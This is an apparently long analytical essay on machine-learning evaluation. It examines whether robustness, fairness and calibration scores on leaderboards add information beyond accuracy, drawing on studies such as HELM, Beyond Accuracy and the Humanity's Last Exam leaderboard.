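The shifted tests may not have been unfamiliar to CLIP. A test of sketches is out-of-distribution for a model trained on photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include many sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* filtered a large web collection so that the training images differed in style from the test images, then trained CLIP models on what was left. According to *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), which sums up the finding as an "illusion", much of the apparent success of large models on unfamiliar data came from test-like images in their training data.

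The choice of baseline has a similar effect. ImageNet's test images are ordinary data for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on images from the web. When researchers compare models at equal accuracy on several test sets that together cover every model's training data, CLIP-like models' advantage shrinks. Even without this change in baseline, the advantage depends on the test. Miller and colleagues found two CLIP models only slightly above the line on CIFAR-10.

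CLIP's scores on shifted data are still useful to a buyer whose pictures resemble those on the web, but they are weak evidence that the model will work well on other kinds of pictures.

### A wider set of shifts

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) examined how common the line is in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They sorted 36 image datasets into ten tasks, which gave 172 pairs of an ordinary and a shifted dataset. They then adapted more than 31,000 networks to these tasks, starting from nine network designs pretrained on ImageNet and varying the training settings and the number of examples.

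Shifted accuracy rose in a clear line with ordinary accuracy on only some of the dataset pairs. On others, nearly all the networks had the same high ordinary accuracy but very different shifted accuracies. On a third group, every network failed on the shifted data, and on the rest there was no clear trend. Wenzel and colleagues never saw shifted accuracy fall systematically as ordinary accuracy rose, so they still advise developers to maximise ordinary accuracy.

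They also tested which scores predict shifted accuracy. Besides ordinary accuracy, the candidates included calibration error, differences between groups within the data, accuracy under deliberate attack and accuracy on artificially corrupted images. Ordinary accuracy was the best single predictor among the scores measured on ordinary data. They then correlated each remaining score with the part of shifted accuracy that ordinary accuracy did not predict, a method close to partial correlation. Most scores added little. Accuracy on corrupted images, for example, looked like a strong predictor until they accounted for ordinary accuracy.

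Accuracy on other shifted datasets did add a good deal of information. For tasks with several shifted datasets, Wenzel and colleagues predicted a network's accuracy on one of them from its average accuracy on the rest. That average was a better predictor than ordinary accuracy, and it kept much of its predictive value after the adjustment. This is the study's strongest argument for a robustness column, as long as the column uses real data from elsewhere rather than artificially damaged copies of the ordinary test.

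When errors were averaged over all the tasks, no two of the nine network designs changed order between ordinary and shifted data. The best design had errors of 10.1% on ordinary data and 36.4% on shifted data, and the worst had 14.5% and 44.3%. Two designs tied at 12.4% ordinary error but were 2.2 points apart on shifted data. On the pairs with a vertical line, however, the order of the networks on shifted data was largely random from one pair to the next. Someone choosing a design for general use can therefore rely on ordinary accuracy, but someone choosing a network for one hospital should test it on that hospital's data.

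### Checking for a line without labels

Testing a model on new data is expensive because people have to label the data first. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to predict a model's accuracy on new data without labelling it. Two models agree on an image if they give it the same label, right or wrong, so measuring how often they agree doesn't require labelled images.

Across eight datasets, wherever ordinary and shifted accuracy fell close to a line (an R² of at least 0.95), ordinary and shifted agreement did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and offset. Where the linear fit for accuracy was weak (an R² of 0.75 or less), the fit for agreement was similarly weak.

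A leaderboard operator could therefore run a panel of models on unlabelled images from a new source and plot how often each pair of models agrees on them against how often the pair agrees on the ordinary test. If the points fall close to a line, the operator can use that line to estimate each model's accuracy on the new images, and a new column for it would barely change the ranking. If the points scatter, labelling the images is probably worthwhile. This relationship has been observed but isn't guaranteed, so it would be sensible to label a small sample as a check.

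### Equal accuracy, different failures

D'Amour and colleagues call the problem behind the vertical line underspecification. Standard training looks for a model that does well on the ordinary data, and many different models do equally well there. One may recognise a tumour by the shape of the cells and another by the colour of the hospital's dye. These two models score the same on the ordinary test but differently on images from a hospital that uses another dye.

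The differences can come from the seed, a random number that sets a model's starting point before training. Teney, Oh and Abbasnejad (2022) cite the finding by D'Amour and colleagues that changing only the seed can produce widely different shifted accuracies on Camelyon17. McCoy and colleagues found the same in language when they trained copies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had similar accuracy on the ordinary test, but their scores varied widely on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that only look for shared words.

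A stress test can break such ties, but its score describes only the trained copy that was tested. If the developer retrains the model with a new seed, that score may no longer apply, even though ordinary accuracy will barely change.

### Tests on which better models do worse

In principle, accuracy on unfamiliar data can fall as ordinary accuracy rises. Suppose cows stand on grass in the training photographs and on sand in the shifted ones, and camels do the reverse. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on the training photographs and the worse it does on the shifted ones. Researchers call such a misleading cue a spurious correlation.

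Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that Wenzel and colleagues missed such cases because of the models they compared. They took ten networks that differed only in their seeds, retrained the last layer of each on Camelyon17, and recorded both accuracies after every pass through the data. Within most of the ten, accuracy on the shifted data fell as ordinary accuracy rose. The pattern became much clearer when they added models trained with a special method to rely on different features. When they plotted only the standard models from the last pass, with all ten networks together, they got the same vertical line as Wenzel and colleagues.

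They found negative relationships on four of five further datasets. One contained scientific abstracts that a small version of BERT had to sort into 172 subjects, with test papers from a different period than the training papers. Another contained bird photographs in which the link between bird and background reverses from training to test.

This matters a lot to a developer deciding when to stop training, because the version with the best ordinary accuracy may not be the best one to release. It matters less for a leaderboard, which compares finished models from different developers. The negative trends mostly appeared among versions of the same network, often within a narrow range of ordinary accuracy.

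Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training examples, together with many features irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to make ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data negatively correlated. They prove conditions under which a simple linear classifier must have a large error on shifted data.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that accuracy on unfamiliar data can rise with ordinary accuracy across a whole test but fall with it on a subset of that test. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used an optimisation method to search each test of unfamiliar data for a subset of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from a hospital system missing from the training data, the correlation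 between the two accuracies was 0.86 across 1,800 models, but it was −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 X-rays (77% of the test). Models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions, including those affecting the lining of the lungs.

Several checks count against the search having found these negative correlations by chance. The models used to choose a subset were different from those used to measure the correlation on it, and the result held when the two groups came from different families of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the subsets of examples that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero. The size of the problem varied, and on PACS, a set of objects drawn in different artistic styles, the negative subset was only 8% of the test and had a correlation of just −0.33.

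In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shifted test can reveal that a model relies on spurious correlations. They show that under those conditions, accuracy on the shifted test does not closely track ordinary accuracy. On most of the popular shifted tests they audited, it does, so they consider these tests unsuitable for detecting reliance on spurious correlations. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung also showed the tube that doctors had inserted to treat it, so the model could succeed by looking for the tube and would miss the untreated patients who most needed a diagnosis.

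If they are right, a robustness column that follows accuracy closely may be redundant because the test was too gentle, and a harder test could still separate the models. But their advice to prefer tests without a line needs some care, because a test full of labelling mistakes would also show no line. Ren and colleagues' warning about uncorrelated safety benchmarks applies here too. The better reason to choose a test is that its shift matches a change that will happen in use, such as the arrival of patients who have not yet been treated.

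Ordinary accuracy is also an imperfect guide to detecting unfamiliar data, which is a separate skill from being accurate on it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested methods for detecting out-of-distribution images on many differently trained models. Averaged over the methods, detection improved with ordinary accuracy up to a point and then got worse.

### Language models

No published study appears to have tested whether the line holds for current chat models. The evidence from text comes mostly from much older systems. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues included a dataset of online comments, which 710 models ranging from BERT to GPT-2 (2019) classified as toxic or not. On a subset containing about half of the shifted comments, models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse.

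They also tested vision-language models, without extra training, on the image subsets they had found. The negative relationships disappeared, and the correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because the models may have trained on neither set of images, so that both were unfamiliar, or may have seen both on the web.

Testing chat models poses the same difficulty. Their training data cover much of the public web, so it's unclear which exams count as ordinary and which as shifted. The rewording experiments of Lunardi and colleagues come closest to a test on shifted data. The ranking barely changed in them, but a reworded question requires the same knowledge as the original.

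A fairer test would pair a public benchmark with a new one that different people wrote to the same specification, as the repeat collections did for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most models' scores on the two benchmarks would probably fall near a line, but any model that had memorised the public questions would fall below it, which a buyer couldn't learn from the public score alone.

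## What happens when the same models are scored on many qualities at once?

Miller and colleagues compared two accuracies at a time. A leaderboard with half a dozen extra columns is harder to judge, because each column can duplicate information in the other columns as well as in accuracy. To find out which ones do, researchers need to score the same models on every quality under the same conditions, as they have done for language models and image classifiers.

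### Seven kinds of score for thirty language models

Before HELM, developers mostly chose which datasets to test their language models on. Liang and colleagues picked 16 core tasks, such as answering questions, summarising news and detecting toxic comments, and found that the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of them in published work. Some prominent models had no test in common. They then ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the same tasks with the same prompts, which raised the figure to 96%. They scored the models on seven qualities: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Not every quality can be sensibly scored on every task, and they measured 98 of the 112 combinations of task and quality.

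All 30 models are now out of date, and the best, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, is older than ChatGPT. The design is still useful because it scores the different qualities on the same tasks. If a leaderboard measures toxicity on one dataset and accuracy on another, the two columns may differ only because the datasets differ.

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated on every task. Text-davinci-002 came first on all three, and an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters was in the top three on each. On some tasks, though, the most accurate model was not the most robust or the fairest.

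Liang and colleagues attribute part of this correlation to how they measured the scores, because their robustness and fairness scores are both kinds of accuracy. The robustness score is a model's accuracy when they add typos and similar errors to the questions, counting its worst result over several altered versions of each question. The fairness score works the same way, except that they change the dialect instead of adding typos.

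The other scores did not follow accuracy so closely. Toxicity and bias, including gender bias, were low on the core tasks and about the same for every model, possibly because the tasks rarely prompted toxic or biased text. Scores this similar add nothing to a ranking. On BBQ, which asks questions about people from different social groups, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers leaned towards common prejudices when the text left the right answer open. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that bias scores can be similar across models on ordinary tasks and differ on a test designed to provoke bias.

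Liang and colleagues found that within one family of models, such as the different sizes of GPT-3, larger models were more accurate but less efficient to run. Across all 30 models, they found no strong trade-off between accuracy and efficiency, because some developers' models were much more accurate than others that were equally efficient.

The relationship between accuracy and calibration depended on the task. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The prompt format could also change accuracy itself. Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when the testers showed it each ending in a separate prompt, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when they listed all four endings in one prompt. A correlation between accuracy and any other score can therefore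 change with the prompt format.

The link between accuracy and robustness also depends on how the text is changed. When models label film reviews as positive or negative, typos and similar errors, which don't change the correct label, barely lower their scores. Contrast sets test whether models notice changes that matter, using reviews that people have edited slightly so that the correct label usually changes. GLM, one of the most accurate models on the original reviews, lost more than 8% on the edited ones.

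### Built-in overlap

Robust accuracy follows ordinary accuracy partly as a matter of arithmetic. It is the product of two numbers:

robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × share of accuracy kept

Suppose three models have ordinary accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%, and typos leave them with different shares of it.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Share kept | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 0.92 | 46% |
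| Y | 70% | 0.85 | 59.5% |
| Z | 90% | 0.90 | 81% |

Robust accuracy ranks the models in the same order as ordinary accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99. The share of accuracy kept ranks X first and Y last, and its correlation with ordinary accuracy is −0.28. Both robustness columns come from the same experiment, but only the share kept shows that Y loses the largest proportion of its accuracy to typos.

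Robust accuracy, the product of accuracy and the share kept, follows accuracy because accuracy varies more than the share kept. Z is 1.8 times as accurate as X, while the largest share is only 1.08 times the smallest. Even if the share kept were unrelated to accuracy, robust accuracy would correlate with accuracy at about 0.98 in a panel where accuracy varied five times as much as the share (both on a logarithmic scale). The strong correlation between the two in HELM is therefore weak evidence that better language models keep a larger share of their accuracy.

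Two models swap places only if the shares of accuracy they keep differ by a larger factor than their accuracies do. X could overtake Z only by scoring above 81% on the questions with typos, which is hardly possible for a model that gets 50% on the clean ones. A rival with 88% accuracy would overtake Z by keeping just over 92% of that accuracy. Built-in overlap therefore hides the most when a panel includes both very weak and very strong models, and much less among leaders a point or two apart.

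Dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues do, removes this overlap, but the result can still mislead in several ways.

- **Level.** X keeps the largest share but gets more than half of the questions with typos wrong.
- **Guessing.** Random answers inflate this score as they do effective robustness. A model that guesses on every question keeps 100% of its accuracy.
- **Noise.** If luck lifts X's ordinary score from 50% to 52% and its robust score stays at 46%, its share falls from 0.92 to 0.88. Luck in the accuracy column pushes the share the other way, which creates a small negative correlation between them.
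- **Losses that shrink as accuracy rises.** Two models on the line from the effective robustness example, with 76% and 90% ordinary accuracy, keep 0.72 and 0.82 of it on shifted data. The second looks more robust, although both have an effective robustness of zero.

For a leaderboard, the most important problem is that dividing by accuracy assumes every ordinary model loses the same fraction of its score. If stronger models usually lose a smaller fraction, the divided score still tracks accuracy, and effective robustness is a better guide to which models are unusual.

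### Nine qualities of 326 image classifiers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 image classifiers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes on nine qualities, using the divided form of robustness. The table gives each quality's Spearman correlation with accuracy.

| Quality | What the score measures | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object focus | How little accuracy drops when the object appears on the wrong background | 0.72 |
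| Corruption robustness | Share of accuracy kept on damaged pictures, such as heavily compressed ones | 0.62 |
| Class balance | How evenly accuracy and confidence are spread over the classes | 0.53 |
| Adversarial robustness | Share of accuracy kept when an attacker makes tiny changes to the pixels | 0.44 |
| Out-of-domain robustness | Share of accuracy kept on sketches, cartoons and other styles | 0.35 |
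| Size | Number of parameters | 0.31 |
| Shape bias | How often the model goes by an object's shape and not its texture | 0.26 |
| Calibration error | Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) | −0.12 |

Hesse and colleagues conclude that most of these qualities, apart from size and calibration, improve together. The signs of the correlations support this, but the correlations are moderate. With 326 models, any correlation stronger than about 0.11 is statistically significant, so significance is weak evidence that two metrics are redundant. Even object focus, the quality most closely correlated with accuracy, shares only about half of its variation with accuracy, and out-of-domain robustness shares about 12%.

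Scores that are not divided by accuracy tend to follow it more closely. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tested 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in training. Ordinary accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with plain accuracy on the other image tests, excluding two that did not follow accuracy, one with altered textures and one with adversarial attacks. In the other panel, robustness scores divided by accuracy had lower correlations, from 0.35 to 0.62. Built-in overlap predicts a difference in this direction, but the two panels are too different for a strict comparison.

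Hesse and colleagues are inconsistent about calibration. In one passage they report that more accurate models have lower calibration error, but in another they leave accuracy off their list of qualities significantly related to calibration error. Their appendix gives a correlation of −0.12 with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 3% of the time. This is significant by the usual 5% standard, but the relationship accounts for less than 2% of the variation, so accuracy is almost no guide to calibration in this panel. The correlation was positive among convolutional networks, which scan a picture in small patches, and negative among transformers, which relate all parts of it to one another, but neither result was significant.

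Some secondary metrics correlate more strongly with each other than with accuracy. Corruption robustness and out-of-domain robustness correlate at 0.80, and class balance correlates with them at 0.73 and 0.76, respectively. A leaderboard that already included one of the three would gain less information from the other two than their correlations with accuracy suggest.

Class balance also overlaps with accuracy by definition, because a model that is right about every picture is equally accurate on every class. Its correlation of 0.49 with calibration error may also come from how it is defined. The score rewards similar confidence across classes, so a model with the same low confidence in every class would score well on balance but have high calibration error. Vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures as CLIP does, fit this description. The 24 in one comparison averaged 0.90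 on class balance, against 0.79 for standard models, but their calibration error was nearly eight times as high.

Dividing by accuracy can hide which of these models does better on unusual styles. One CLIP model has an ordinary accuracy of 63% and an out-of-domain robustness of 1.12, so it did better on the unusual styles than on ordinary photographs. This is possible because at least one of the style tests uses only 16 broad classes. SigLIP 2, a newer model from Google, has an accuracy of 82% and a robustness of 1.06. CLIP therefore ranks first on robustness, but multiplying each model's robustness by its ordinary accuracy gives about 71% on the unusual styles for CLIP and 87% for SigLIP 2, which makes SigLIP 2 the better choice for classifying sketches.

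### Training recipes that separate the scores

Accuracy and robustness are different qualities, because a change in training can greatly alter one while barely affecting the other. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 networks trained in standard ways with versions of the same networks trained using A1, a recipe with 600 passes through the data and modern techniques for altering the pictures. Average accuracy rose only from 0.79 to 0.80, but corruption robustness fell from 0.50 to 0.06 and adversarial robustness rose from 0.12 to 0.47. The researchers suggest that the long training fits the models too closely to ordinary pictures.

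These figures match the entries for individual models in their appendix, but both changes are doubtful. The A1 version of ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 0.80 and a corruption robustness of 0.05, so it labelled only about 4% of the damaged pictures correctly. Gavrikov and Keuper tested an A1 version of ResNet-50 on the same collection and got 50.9%. For the standard ResNet-50, the two studies nearly agree, with shares of 0.51 and 0.54.

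The appendix also lists three neighbouring sizes of RegNet, all with standard training. The smallest and largest have corruption robustness of 0.55 and 0.57, while the middle one has 0.02. This is more likely to come from a fault in the testing, such as preparing the damaged pictures wrongly for some models, than from a real drop in robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that some published results are not comparable because researchers prepared the test pictures inconsistently.

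The gain in adversarial robustness depends on the attack. Hesse and colleagues used two simple attacks for their main results and repeated the comparison with AutoAttack, a stronger set of four. Under AutoAttack, the A1 models kept 0.05 of their accuracy, compared with 0.03 for the standard models. In a separate comparison of 11 networks, adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked pictures, raised the same score from 0.04 to 0.68. The A1 recipe seems to have made the simple attacks less effective without making the models much more robust to stronger ones.

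Errors of this size would affect the correlations too. The A1 recipe and its two shorter versions account for 57 of the 326 models. These 57 are all convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet set, and they combine low corruption robustness with high adversarial robustness. Hesse and colleagues found no correlation between the two across the whole panel, although an earlier study had found a positive one. They did find a negative correlation among convolutional networks trained on standard ImageNet, but not among those trained on a larger set. The 57 models are probably part of the reason. They also add scatter to the relationship between accuracy and corruption robustness, so the true correlation may well be higher than 0.62.

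Gavrikov and Keuper, who prepared the images in the same way for every model, provide better evidence that training can separate the scores. The table shows four versions of ResNet-50, none trained on extra data.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on damaged pictures | Share kept | Accuracy under a mild attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 41.1% | 0.54 | 18.4% |
| A1 recipe | 80.1% | 50.9% | 0.64 | 27.7% |
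| Distorted training pictures (DeepAugment with AugMix) | 75.8% | 59.5% | 0.79 | 40.4% |
| Adversarial training | 72.0% | 38.8% | 0.54 | 66.4% |

Training on distorted pictures lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than half a point and raised it on damaged ones by 18 points. Adversarial training did not change the share of accuracy kept on damaged pictures, but it more than tripled accuracy under attack. Someone who saw only accuracy on clean pictures would pick the A1 version, which ranks second of the four on damaged pictures and third under attack.

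### Why another panel showed mostly independent scores

In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Corso and colleagues scored over 500 models on three real-world datasets. They measured accuracy on ordinary data, robustness to shifted data, adversarial robustness, calibration, and the ability to detect unfamiliar data. The five scores were largely independent, and the few exceptions seemed specific to one dataset. They connect this with underspecification, because modern networks are flexible enough that improving one quality still leaves room for them to be good or bad at the others.

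The two studies' numbers are closer than their conclusions. Hesse and colleagues found that most qualities improve together, while Corso and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Both groups measured accuracy, robustness to unfamiliar data, adversarial robustness and calibration. Among these four qualities, the strongest correlation Hesse and colleagues report is 0.44, between accuracy and adversarial robustness, which means the two share about 19% of their variation. The other correlations lie between −0.12 and 0.35. The high correlations in that study involve corruption robustness, object focus and class balance, and Corso and colleagues have no score that corresponds to the last two.

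How the models differ probably explains much of what remains. More training data, for example, improves several qualities at once. Hesse and colleagues compared 16 transformers trained on standard ImageNet with 16 similar ones trained on a much larger version. The larger dataset raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.84, corruption robustness from 0.69 to 0.75 and out-of-domain robustness from 0.61 to 0.69, and it cut calibration error by about 40%. Only adversarial robustness got worse, from 0.21 to 0.17. Corso and colleagues also found that extra data, averaging several models and starting from a large pretrained model each improved several scores at once.

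Techniques aimed at one quality can make another worse. In the comparison of 11 networks, adversarial training raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.52 under the simple attacks but lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74.

School pupils show the same pattern. Across all ages, maths and reading scores rise together because older pupils have had more schooling. Within one year group, extra maths lessons improve maths but do little for reading. Similarly, scores will correlate across models that differ mainly in size and training data, but will look independent across similar models trained with different special techniques, so the two results can both be right.

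### Adding the scores together

Hesse and colleagues combine nine partly related scores into one number, called QUBA. They measure how many standard deviations each of a model's scores is from the panel's average, then take a weighted average of the results. The default weights are 1 each for accuracy, calibration, class balance and size, one half each for object focus and shape bias, and one third for each of the three kinds of robustness. When they recomputed the averages and standard deviations from random sets of 100 models, the rankings barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.97.

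Replacing the simple adversarial attacks with AutoAttack had a much larger effect. With the simple attacks, the five best models on QUBA had accuracies of 0.85 to 0.88, and none had adversarial training. With AutoAttack, the top five were all adversarially trained, with accuracies of 0.73 to 0.77. Adversarial robustness has only an eighteenth of the total weight, but AutoAttack defeated nearly every model, so the average robustness score fell to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.03. A model that kept 0.72 of its accuracy was then more than 20 standard deviations above average. One version of the ConvNeXt network rose from 0.36 to 1.45 on QUBA, and most of its new score came from adversarial robustness.

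Hesse and colleagues consider AutoAttack unsuitable for their benchmark for this reason, and they note that users can change the weights. An operator could also limit how far any one column moves the total. Either way, a buyer would still need the separate columns to see whether a high total came from accuracy or from resistance to an attack that may never happen.

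## Does calibration say anything that accuracy does not?

Calibration seems well worth reporting alongside accuracy. Accuracy barely predicted calibration among the 326 image classifiers studied by Hesse and colleagues, and in HELM, more accurate models were better calibrated on some tasks and worse calibrated on others. But researchers measure calibration with several formulas, and some of the resulting scores mostly track accuracy.

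### Four ways to score confidence

All the formulas use the model's confidence in its answer to each question and whether that answer was right. The confidence can be the probability the model computes internally for the answer, or a percentage it writes when the tester asks for one.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

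ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Root mean square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero on both.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome over all questions, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with 80% confidence scores 0.04 on a question it gets right and 0.64 on one it gets wrong, so lower is better. Some versions, including the one Ren and colleagues use, also count the probabilities of the options the model did not choose.

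AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

Four invented models show how far the scores can disagree.

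| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% on every answer | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Q | 80% on every answer | 90% | 10 points | 10 points | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| R | 90% on half its answers, 30% on the rest, and right that often | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| S | As R, but states 100% in place of 90% and 80% in place of 30% | 60% | 30 points | 36 points | 0.28 | 0.81 |

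P and R have the best calibration error, Q has the best Brier score, and R and S share the best AUROC. P is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, and recalibrating it wouldn't change that. S is badly overconfident, but a buyer who has a few hundred questions with known answers could learn that S is right about 30% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and correct for it.

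Calibration error need not track accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if its answers are all wrong and 100% if they are all right.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score does have such a connection, because it is the sum of two terms:

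Brier score = average of (confidence − accuracy at that confidence)² + average of [accuracy × (1 − accuracy) at that confidence]

The first term measures calibration and is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second is called refinement. P's calibration term is 0 and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, for a total of 0.24. Q's calibration term is (0.8 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Q's total of 0.10 is the better score, although Q is worse calibrated.

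Refinement depends only on accuracy when a model has the same confidence in every answer. R has the same accuracy as P but a refinement term of 0.15, because it separates the questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. Calibration errors have to be large to matter much, since an error of 10 points adds only 0.01 to the Brier score, while raising accuracy from 60% to 90% lowers it by 0.15. Across a panel that runs from weak to strong models, the Brier score will therefore mostly follow accuracy, which is another case of built-in overlap.

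Ren and colleagues measured how closely each score follows accuracy.

| Models | Test | RMS calibration error: correlation with accuracy | Brier score: correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | MMLU | 20.1% | 95.5% |
| Base models, before chat training | MMLU | 2.5% | 98.6% |
| Image classifiers | ImageNet | 15.2% | 98.5% |

Switching to a test of common sense or medical knowledge barely changed these results. Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is suitable for comparing calibration methods on a single model but misleading for comparing different models, for which they recommend RMS calibration error. The Brier correlations are so high that the number of models hardly matters. The low correlations are less certain, since with 26 chat models an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.55.

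A model can get a perfect calibration error by stating its average accuracy on every question, as P does. The Brier score avoids this problem because a model's expected score is best when it states its true chance of being right on each question. Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score for this reason. It tested 15 models on 200 private questions, and the most accurate model did not have the best Brier score. Several reasonably accurate models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably low confidence. On a question with four options, random guessing with 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.19, while a model that is right 75% of the time and always states 100% scores a worse 0.25. So the Brier score can still rank models differently than accuracy does when their confidence is far enough off. A leaderboard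 operator could avoid the problem by reporting the two terms separately.

### When calibration error turns into accuracy

RMS calibration error can also become redundant with accuracy on a test where every model is overconfident. If a model's confidence is higher than its accuracy in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. If all the models also have about the same average confidence, the calibration column is roughly a constant minus accuracy, so it ranks the models about as accuracy does.

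A model that always states 90% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 82 points if its accuracy is 8%, and 16 points if its accuracy is 74%. The more accurate model looks five times better calibrated, but neither model's confidence helps a user choose which answers to trust. RMS calibration error equals ECE here because all the answers fall in one bin.

### The calibration column on Humanity's Last Exam

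Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard collects an answer and a confidence estimate from each model and uses them to compute RMS calibration error. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 8.0% and 83% for its o1 model. o1's accuracy was about five points higher and its calibration error six points lower, which is roughly the difference we would expect if both models gave the same confidence for every answer.

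In late November 2026 the leaderboard listed accuracy for 55 models, from 2.7% to 54.8%, and calibration error for 53 of them. Across the 53, the two columns have a correlation of −0.83, so accuracy accounts for about 69% of the variation in calibration error. The line that fits them best is:

calibration error ≈ 84 − 1.02 × accuracy

A model that always stated 84% confidence would have a calibration error of 84 minus its accuracy, which is almost the same line. The improvement in calibration error over time also comes mostly from improvement in accuracy. From the bottom of the leaderboard to the top, accuracy rises by 52 points and calibration error falls by 50, from 89 to 39. If every model always stated 92% confidence, calibration error would fall by nearly the same amount.

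The calibration column still adds some information. Models typically lie nine or ten points from the line, which is more than chance should produce on 2,500 questions. Among the 24 models with accuracies above 15%, the correlation weakens to −0.51, and accuracy explains only about 26% of the variation. The table compares several models' calibration errors with the error each would have if it always stated 84% confidence. The model names come from a May 2026 table in Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose figures match rows on the leaderboard.

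| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second place in November | 46.5% | 20 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 51 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38 | 40 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47 | 48 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 24.4% | 67 | 60 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 | 80 |

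The first two models are almost equally accurate, so a buyer could not have learned from accuracy that their calibration errors are 31 points apart. RMS calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the second-placed model's average confidence was at most about 67%. Gemini's must have been higher unless its calibration errors were very uneven.

The calibration error column is worth printing by Haberman's criterion. If a new set of questions moved each model's calibration error by about three points, the column's reliability would be about 0.97 across the panel and 0.94 among the 24 leaders. Both values are well above the strength of the column's correlation with accuracy, which is 0.83 across the panel and 0.51 among the leaders.

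However, a low calibration error does not show that a model can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. The second-placed model could have got an error near zero by stating 46.5% confidence every time. An AUROC column would show whether a model can make this distinction, but the leaderboard doesn't have one.

The choice of questions also inflates the errors. Scale Labs and its partners considered a question only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than chance if it was multiple-choice. Even a model well calibrated on ordinary exams will probably look overconfident on questions selected because similar models got them wrong. The column therefore measures calibration on unusually hard questions, and a buyer with easier ones should expect smaller errors.

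### Older and newer image networks

Higher accuracy has come with worse calibration in some generations of image classifiers and better calibration in others. In 2017, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that many deeper and wider networks, though usually more accurate, were poorly calibrated. Four years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that newer, larger models such as vision transformers were both more accurate and better calibrated than the convolutional networks in the earlier study.

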